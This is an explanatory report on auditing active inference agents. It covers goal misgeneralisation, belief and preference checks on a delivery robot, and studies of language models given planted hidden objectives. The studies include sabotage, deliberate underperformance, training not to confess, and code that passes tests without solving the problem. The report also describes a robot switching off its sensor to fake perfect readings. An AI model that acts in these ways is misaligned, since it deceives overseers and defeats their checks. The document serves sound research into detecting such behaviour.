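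In the platform game CoinRun, the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent that learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

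The reward was correct in each case but did not distinguish the intended goal from a proxy that coincided with it in training. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. In the maze, however, agents kept using the corner as a guide even when the cheese could be anywhere in a fairly large area around it.

The two components of the CoinRun agent learned different proxies. The actor, which chose the moves, learned to move right, and the critic, which estimated future reward, learned to value a location. Someone who examined the critic to find the agent's goal would therefore have got an answer that did not match the agent's behaviour.

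In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain when training can fail to correct a proxy. Suppose that the proxy and the true goal differ in a share α of training situations, and that total reward lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly then loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible reward may therefore settle on the proxy whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if the shock sensor misreported the parcel on one training trip in 1,000, training that came within 0.01 of the best possible reward might produce a robot that pursues the sensor reading instead of intact parcels.

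Their alternative is to train the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of an optimal agent. They prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In their grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but did not always succeed. The approach assumes that the designer can create situations that distinguish the goals and has a reliable reward signal in them. The second assumption would fail for a robot whose only evidence about the parcel came from the sensor.

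Earlier goals can also survive later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents had one target, and the other 96 had two in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in 276 kinds of two-object maze that it had not seen in training and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

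The researchers fitted a score to every object, so that the probability of choosing one over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Log preferences in C work in much the same way. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even where training had not required any. After training on a second target, agents still valued features of the first that the second lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more valuable and the agents learned less about the new feature. An auditor who knew only the final training goal would therefore have an incomplete idea of what these agents sought.

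It is hard to predict which feature an agent will adopt. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that researchers cannot yet show conclusively that such agents have learned a goal, and that wrong goals and failed abilities are often hard to tell apart. Langosco and colleagues accept that other proxies could explain some of the behaviour, though they ran extra tests to support "move right" over "move to the wall" in CoinRun.

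### What the evidence implies for active inference agents

All of those experiments used reinforcement learning agents, which have no separate preference distribution that an auditor could read. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a case closer to active inference, in which an agent plans with one model of how the world changes and another of reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

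Suppose the damage-seeking robot wrongly believes that route 1 is clear on 90 per cent of trips. With γ at 16, it almost always takes route 2, because it expects more damage there, and 35 per cent of its parcels arrive damaged. If an engineer corrects its belief to the true figure of 40 per cent, the robot switches to route 1 and the damage rate rises to 50 per cent. An auditor who found the false belief first and had it corrected would have made the robot more harmful.

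The active inference studies closest to this problem did not test whether a person who could see the full preference distribution would notice a bad goal in it. Sajid and colleagues' agents learned to prefer holes, and Pepper's agents learned to prefer walls, but the researchers had not given them a task that they could learn incorrectly. Torresan and colleagues set every goal by hand, chose none that conflicted with the task, and left learned preferences for future work.

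A calculation suggests that C could help an auditor in a simple case. Suppose an agent that learns preferences by counting played CoinRun with four labelled outcomes: getting the coin and reaching the end, only getting the coin, only reaching the end, and neither. Each outcome starts with a count of 1. After 100 training episodes with the coin at the end, the preference for getting both is 101/104, or 0.97, while the preferences for only the coin and only the end are each 1/104. Before anyone moved the coin, an auditor could see from this tie that training had given the agent no reason to choose the coin over the end of the level. If the outcomes were unlabelled categories in a deep agent, the auditor would see two equal small numbers and would first have to discover that one of them stood for the coin.

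## How an auditor can test a breakdown against the world

The breakdown of expected free energy (G) shows an auditor an agent's predictions and preferences. To judge whether the predictions are accurate and the preferences acceptable, the auditor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as delivery records, the designer's original settings or new test cases. Five checks use such evidence, and each misses a different kind of fault.

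| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare predictions with outcomes | Independent records of what happened | False predictions about plans the agent carries out | Bad preferences, and false beliefs about rejected plans |
| Rescore the plans | A second set of beliefs and the designer's preferences | Whether a bad choice comes from beliefs or preferences | Errors that the auditor shares with the agent |
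| Change one number | A copy of the agent to run | Whether that number affects the choice as claimed | Whether the number is true |
| Trace the preferences | A log of every change to them | Which preferences the designer set | Whether the designer chose well |
| Vary one feature of the situation | Test cases that separate possible meanings | What a hidden state responds to | Features that nobody thought to vary |

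### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The mistaken delivery robot believes that route 1 is clear on 90 per cent of trips, when the true figure is 40 per cent. It predicts that 87.5 per cent of parcels will arrive intact, but only half do. Write p*(o) for the true probability of outcome o and q(o|π) for the robot's prediction. On average, each trip yields

Σₒ p*(o) ln[ p*(o) / q(o|π) ]

nats of evidence for the true rate over the robot's prediction. For route 1 this is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.875) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.125), or 0.413 nats. Eight trips yield 3.3 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1 against the robot's prediction.

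An auditor who does not know the true rate can still calculate how unusual the record would be if the robot were right. If four of eight parcels arrive damaged, for example, the probability of a result at least that bad is only 0.011 under the robot's prediction. But short records can mislead. In about one in seven runs of eight trips, no more than two parcels would arrive damaged, and the evidence would favour the robot's false prediction.

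Smaller errors take more trips to detect. If the road were clear on 70 per cent of trips, the auditor would need about 41 trips to reach the same odds. Errors about rare outcomes can take even more. Suppose the robot predicts a collision on one trip in 1,000 and the true rate is one in 100. Reaching odds of 27 to 1 would take about 230 trips, with more than two collisions on average. The auditor would do better to look at near misses or the records of other vehicles.

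A record of parcels does not show which belief is wrong. Half of the parcels would also arrive damaged if the road were clear on 90 per cent of trips, as the robot believes, and only 53 per cent of parcels survived a clear road. A record of the road would identify the wrong belief. It would also provide more evidence (0.751 nats per trip), because the robot's error is larger for the road than for the parcel.

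Even a prediction that matches the overall record may be wrong in particular conditions. The robot that could not represent ice learned to predict that 74 per cent of deliveries on route 1 would arrive intact, which was the correct average. If the auditor sorted the deliveries by temperature, about 15 icy mornings would be enough to reach odds of 27 to 1 against that prediction. But the auditor would first have to suspect that temperature mattered.

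The damage-seeking robot would pass all of these tests. It predicts that half of the parcels on route 1 will arrive intact, and half do. Comparing predictions with outcomes tests only the robot's beliefs, so it cannot show that the robot has the wrong preferences. It also cannot test beliefs about a road the robot never takes, unless someone else drives there.

### Free energy as a sign of a bad model

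Proponents of active inference can reply that the agent already checks its own predictions. Variational free energy (F) measures how well the model fits the observations, and Wilson and colleagues write that minimising free energy "already yields accurate beliefs". Torresan and colleagues describe the agent's goal as synchronising its generative model with the generative process.

The mistaken robot's F does provide evidence that its model is wrong. With exact inference, F after each trip equals the surprise of the outcome, which is 0.134 nats for an intact parcel and 2.079 for a damaged one. The robot expects these to average 0.377 nats on route 1, but they actually average 1.106. An auditor who asked for a running average of F alongside the breakdown of G would soon see the discrepancy.

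An auditor needs to compare F with its expected average, because a high F alone does not show that the model is wrong. A robot with correct beliefs about route 1 would still average 0.693 nats there, since each parcel is as likely to be damaged as not.

Learning can also remove the warning without making the model accurate, because a learner settles on the beliefs that Xu and colleagues call "least contradicted by the evidence". The robot that saw only parcels and attributed ice damage to blocked roads averages 0.573 nats on route 1, exactly as it expects. A model that included the morning's ice would average 0.468 nats. The robot cannot detect this 0.105-nat difference because it has no such model to compare with its own. F can rank the models an agent can consider, but someone else has to propose a model outside that set.

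Tampering with a sensor can make F look even better. If the robot switches off its shock sensor and knows that the reading will stay at "intact", every reading is certain in advance, so F is zero on every trip, whatever happens to the parcels.

Xu and colleagues also describe a method, again from Esponda and Pouzo, for working out before the agent runs which behaviours could persist. The analyst starts with all the actions available to the agent and removes any that would not be optimal under any belief the agent could learn from the actions still on the list, repeating this until no more can be removed. Under the theorem's conditions, a learning agent can only settle on the remaining actions or alternate between them, so Xu and colleagues argue that an agent is guaranteed to be safe only if all of these are aligned. With the approval rates that let their assistant get stuck on agreeing,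 both replies remain on the list, so a designer who used the method would know of the risk in advance. However, the method requires the true probabilities of each outcome, which an auditor may not have.

### Rescoring the plans with other beliefs and preferences

An auditor who has better figures for the road can put them into the robot's calculation. If the robot also learns its preferences, the auditor should rescore each route with both the designer's preferences and the learned ones.

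Suppose the mistaken robot makes its 50 trips on route 1 and updates its preferences only at the end. Its preference for an intact parcel then falls from 0.9 to 0.567, as in the earlier example. The table gives G for all four combinations, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Beliefs | Preferences | G for route 1 | G for route 2 | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Designer's | 0.232 | 0.546 | Route 1, by 0.314 |
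| Agent's | Learned | 0.453 | 0.334 | Route 2, by 0.120 |
| Auditor's | Designer's | 0.890 | 0.546 | Route 2, by 0.344 |
| Auditor's | Learned | 0.389 | 0.334 | Route 2, by 0.055 |

To isolate the effect of the false belief, the auditor keeps the designer's preferences and changes only the beliefs. The better route changes from route 1 to route 2, so the false belief is enough to explain why the robot took the wrong road for 50 trips.

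To isolate what learning did to the robot's goal, the auditor keeps the accurate beliefs and changes only the preferences. Route 2 then loses most of its advantage.

The robot's beliefs and learned preferences together determine its next choice. It will favour route 2, although it still believes that route 1 is safer. It expects 87.5 per cent of parcels to arrive intact on route 1 and 65 per cent on route 2, and the figure for route 2 is closer to its learned target of 56.7 per cent. Deliveries will improve because the robot is wrong about route 1. The owner might conclude that the robot has corrected its mistake, but a second fault, the low target it learned, has offset the first.

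An auditor who compared only the robot's current calculation with the correct one would miss both faults, because the two calculations favour the same route, route 2. The first uses the robot's beliefs and learned preferences, and the second uses the auditor's beliefs and the designer's preferences. The faults appear only when the auditor changes the beliefs and the preferences separately.

The table also shows why the auditor cannot give one figure for how much the learned preferences contributed. Learning moved the comparison towards route 2 by 0.434 nats under the agent's beliefs, but towards route 1 by 0.289 nats under the auditor's beliefs.

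The auditor should compare the two routes within a row, since a lower G in another row does not necessarily mean a better delivery. It also helps to state how wrong the auditor's estimate could be without changing the result. Under the designer's preferences, route 2 is better as long as route 1 is clear on fewer than 60 per cent of trips, so the estimate of 40 per cent does not have to be exact. A plan missing from the robot's list, such as the third road, gets no score unless the auditor adds it.

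Wilson and colleagues make a similar separation for empowerment, their measure of an agent's control over what it will observe. They distinguish the agent's beliefs from the true probabilities. They also distinguish potential empowerment, which assumes that the agent can choose any action, from actual empowerment, which takes its preferences into account. For example, a footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball anywhere, but wants to score and so has only one real option. Wilson and colleagues say they have no working definition of what an agent can truly do when both its mistakes and its preferences are considered, and they calculate only the potential empowerment that the agent believes it has.

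### Changing one number and watching the choice

If the robot took route 1 because it believed the road was usually clear, changing that belief enough should change the choice. An auditor can test this explanation on a copy of the robot. With the designer's preferences, lowering the probability of a clear road from 0.9 to 0.7 should leave route 1 ahead, and lowering it to 0.5 should put route 2 ahead. The auditor can test preferences in the same way. If the auditor sets them to 0.5 and 0.5, the routes' scores will differ only because of information, and the robot should favour route 2.

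This check can show that an explanation leaves out habit. Suppose the robot's habits give route 1 a weight of 0.95 and route 2 a weight of 0.05, with a precision γ of 1. The robot takes route 1 with probability 0.96. If the auditor lowers the probability of a clear road from 0.9 to 0.4, G now favours route 2, but the robot still takes route 1 with probability 0.93. Its belief about the road therefore has little effect on the choice.

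When software calculates G directly from the tables, the effect of an edit follows by arithmetic. The check is more useful for a sentence that a language model wrote about the decision, or for a deep agent whose separately trained networks may not work together as the formula implies. The check cannot show whether the original belief was true.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to explanations of language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. This supports the explanation that the original names caused the error.

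They then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help an AI predict which edits will change a behaviour. With each of the three tools, the AI predicted no better than it did from the transcript alone. The tools usually described both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change it. An active inference agent has an advantage here because the formula for G connects each belief and preference to the choice, but the formula does not show whether the agent's beliefs about the road are correct.

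### Recording where the preferences came from

A robot that learns preferences by counting can store the designer's counts separately from those it adds through experience.

| Source | Intact | Damaged | Preference for intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 50 trips on route 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Total in use | 34 | 26 | 0.567 |

With the separate counts, an auditor can remove the 50 trips and recover the designer's preference of 0.9. The log should also include the learning rate, the route and the robot's beliefs at the time, so that the auditor can remove only the trips it made because of a mistake. It should also record whether the sensor was on, since a switched-off sensor would add to the "intact" count after every trip.

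*Auditable Agents* (2026) states that an auditor can reach a defensible verdict only if the audit record lets them recover the action and its context, judge the action against a stated policy, identify the responsible component and rely on the record's integrity. For the delivery robot, the policy might be that only the owner can lower the preference for an intact parcel below 0.9. The log would then show that the learning rule caused a violation, provided that nobody could alter the log undetected.

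A complete history does not make a preference acceptable, since the designer may have chosen badly. The sources of a preference are also harder to separate when a neural network encodes it, as in the method that learns preferences from an expert's demonstrations. Such a network has no counts to subtract, so an auditor would have to retrain it without some of the demonstrations to find out what they had contributed.

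### Finding out what a preferred state responds to

The name of a hidden state is a claim about what makes the agent infer it. Suppose the robot has a state called "parcel intact", which it infers from the shock sensor and a camera. The sensor reading usually matches the parcel's condition, so ordinary deliveries reveal little about which of the two the inferred state follows. The auditor can separate them by presenting an intact parcel with the reading "damaged" and a damaged parcel with the reading "intact". If the inferred state follows the reading both times, a preference for "parcel intact" is in effect a preference for the reading "intact".

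In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) use paired cases in this way to check language models they trained to have medical biases. One model favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They compare its answers on cases that contain this trigger with its answers on matched cases that do not. A high rate of the diagnosis in the first group would not be enough to show the bias, since the model might give that diagnosis to everyone.

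The same method could help with Pepper's unnamed states. If an agent in the grey-walled room preferred one category, that category might respond to the colour or to being close to a wall. An auditor could find out which by showing the model the same view with the wall repainted, then a grey surface farther away.

But a state can respond to a feature without affecting what the agent does. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each model received ten pieces of information, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and its rule used between one and four of them. Many of the tools they tested mainly detected which piece of information was present and its value. Gradient-based tools, which estimate how much a small change in each input would affect the answer, were better at identifying the information the rule used.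 After finding what a state responds to, an auditor should therefore also change the agent's preference for that state and check whether the agent's choices change.

The result applies only to the model as it was during the test. Further learning could change what a state responds to, just as the maze agent's abstract goals moved from one well to another.

### Audits of models with planted goals

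Researchers have planted a bad goal in a language model and kept it secret to test whether auditors could find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues used a model whose hidden objective was to give answers that the reward models used in training would score highly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected it. The techniques in this exercise included sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. In another 2025 exercise that *AuditBench* cites, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

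*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) describes an AI investigator that uncovered a hidden objective in the challenge previously given to human teams. The investigator could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic also released an open replication of the model with the hidden objective. Simple methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs failed to uncover the objective, but a feature related to reinforcement learning was active inside the model.

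Sheshadri and colleagues broadened the test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
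|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods used a second AI model to write varied prompts, without using the target's internals. Access to the internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

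These rates depend on the method used to plant the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give language models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method, but some versions were still much easier to read with their tools than others. Quirks worked into the model's original training data were often among the hardest to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models and found that a tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. An audit can therefore fail because planting the behaviour damaged the model, as well as because a goal is hard to find.

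False alarms also matter. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

An auditor of an explicit active inference model can read its preference distribution directly, which makes the task easier in one respect. The *Pando* results support this. When a model explained its rule faithfully, an auditor who relied on the explanations predicted its decisions at least as well as one who used any of the internal tools. When explanations were missing or misleading, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. A correct breakdown with well-chosen labels resembles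 the faithful explanations. But Zhong and colleagues measured whether auditors could predict decisions, and an auditor can predict the damage-seeking robot's choices perfectly without learning that its owner wants intact parcels.

Some of the failures in *AuditBench* could also happen with a fully visible model. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A tool showed the investigator features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and did not identify the behaviour. An auditor could similarly overlook the significance of an entry in a preference table. For a deep agent whose states have no names, the auditor's task is closer to searching a language model.

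### An audit of an active inference agent

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) comes closest to auditing an active inference agent. The agent tracks demand on the German electricity grid and adjusts generation. At each hourly step, a language model receives the observation, the agent's estimates of demand, a forecast and the chosen action, and explains the action in one sentence. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini in this role.

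The test added 600 megawatts (MW) to every demand reading for ten steps. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 MW, about 0.9 per cent of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from this period mentioned an anomaly or recommended a check. The published example correctly describes the agent's corrupted figures and is therefore wrong about the grid.

The researchers are cautious about this result. The added error was only about 1.5 times the agent's usual error of 403 MW, they tested only one size of error, and they did not test whether a simple statistical detector would have flagged it. Their prompt also told the language model to focus on practical implications and "not the math".

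Their figures show why an auditor needs an independent source. At the last of the ten steps, the false reading was 52,780 MW and the agent's estimate had risen to 52,640 MW. The two differed by only 140 MW because the agent had largely adopted the sensor's error. A separate measurement of demand would have revealed the full 600 MW. The agent's free energy might not have helped either. Its model assumes sensor noise with a standard deviation of 2 MW, far below its usual error, so if the published settings are right, ordinary readings would also have been extremely surprising under the model.

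In a second test, Raval and colleagues gave each language model 20 cases in which the agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which invited a justification. The paper defines a direction as wrong if an action in the opposite direction had a lower G, but an agent that always minimised G would never produce such a case. The researchers say they formalised this definition after the experiment and cannot show that every case meets it.

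Raval and colleagues propose several remedies, including a second source of demand data and a prompt that makes the language model compare the chosen action with the next-best one, but have tested none of them. They point out that their results do not depend on active inference, since any system with an explicit probabilistic belief about demand would have worked. The language model did not receive G, and nobody planted a bad preference to test whether the model would find it. Raval and colleagues suggest that later work could compare the warnings in the explanations with warnings based on the agent's own measures of uncertainty.
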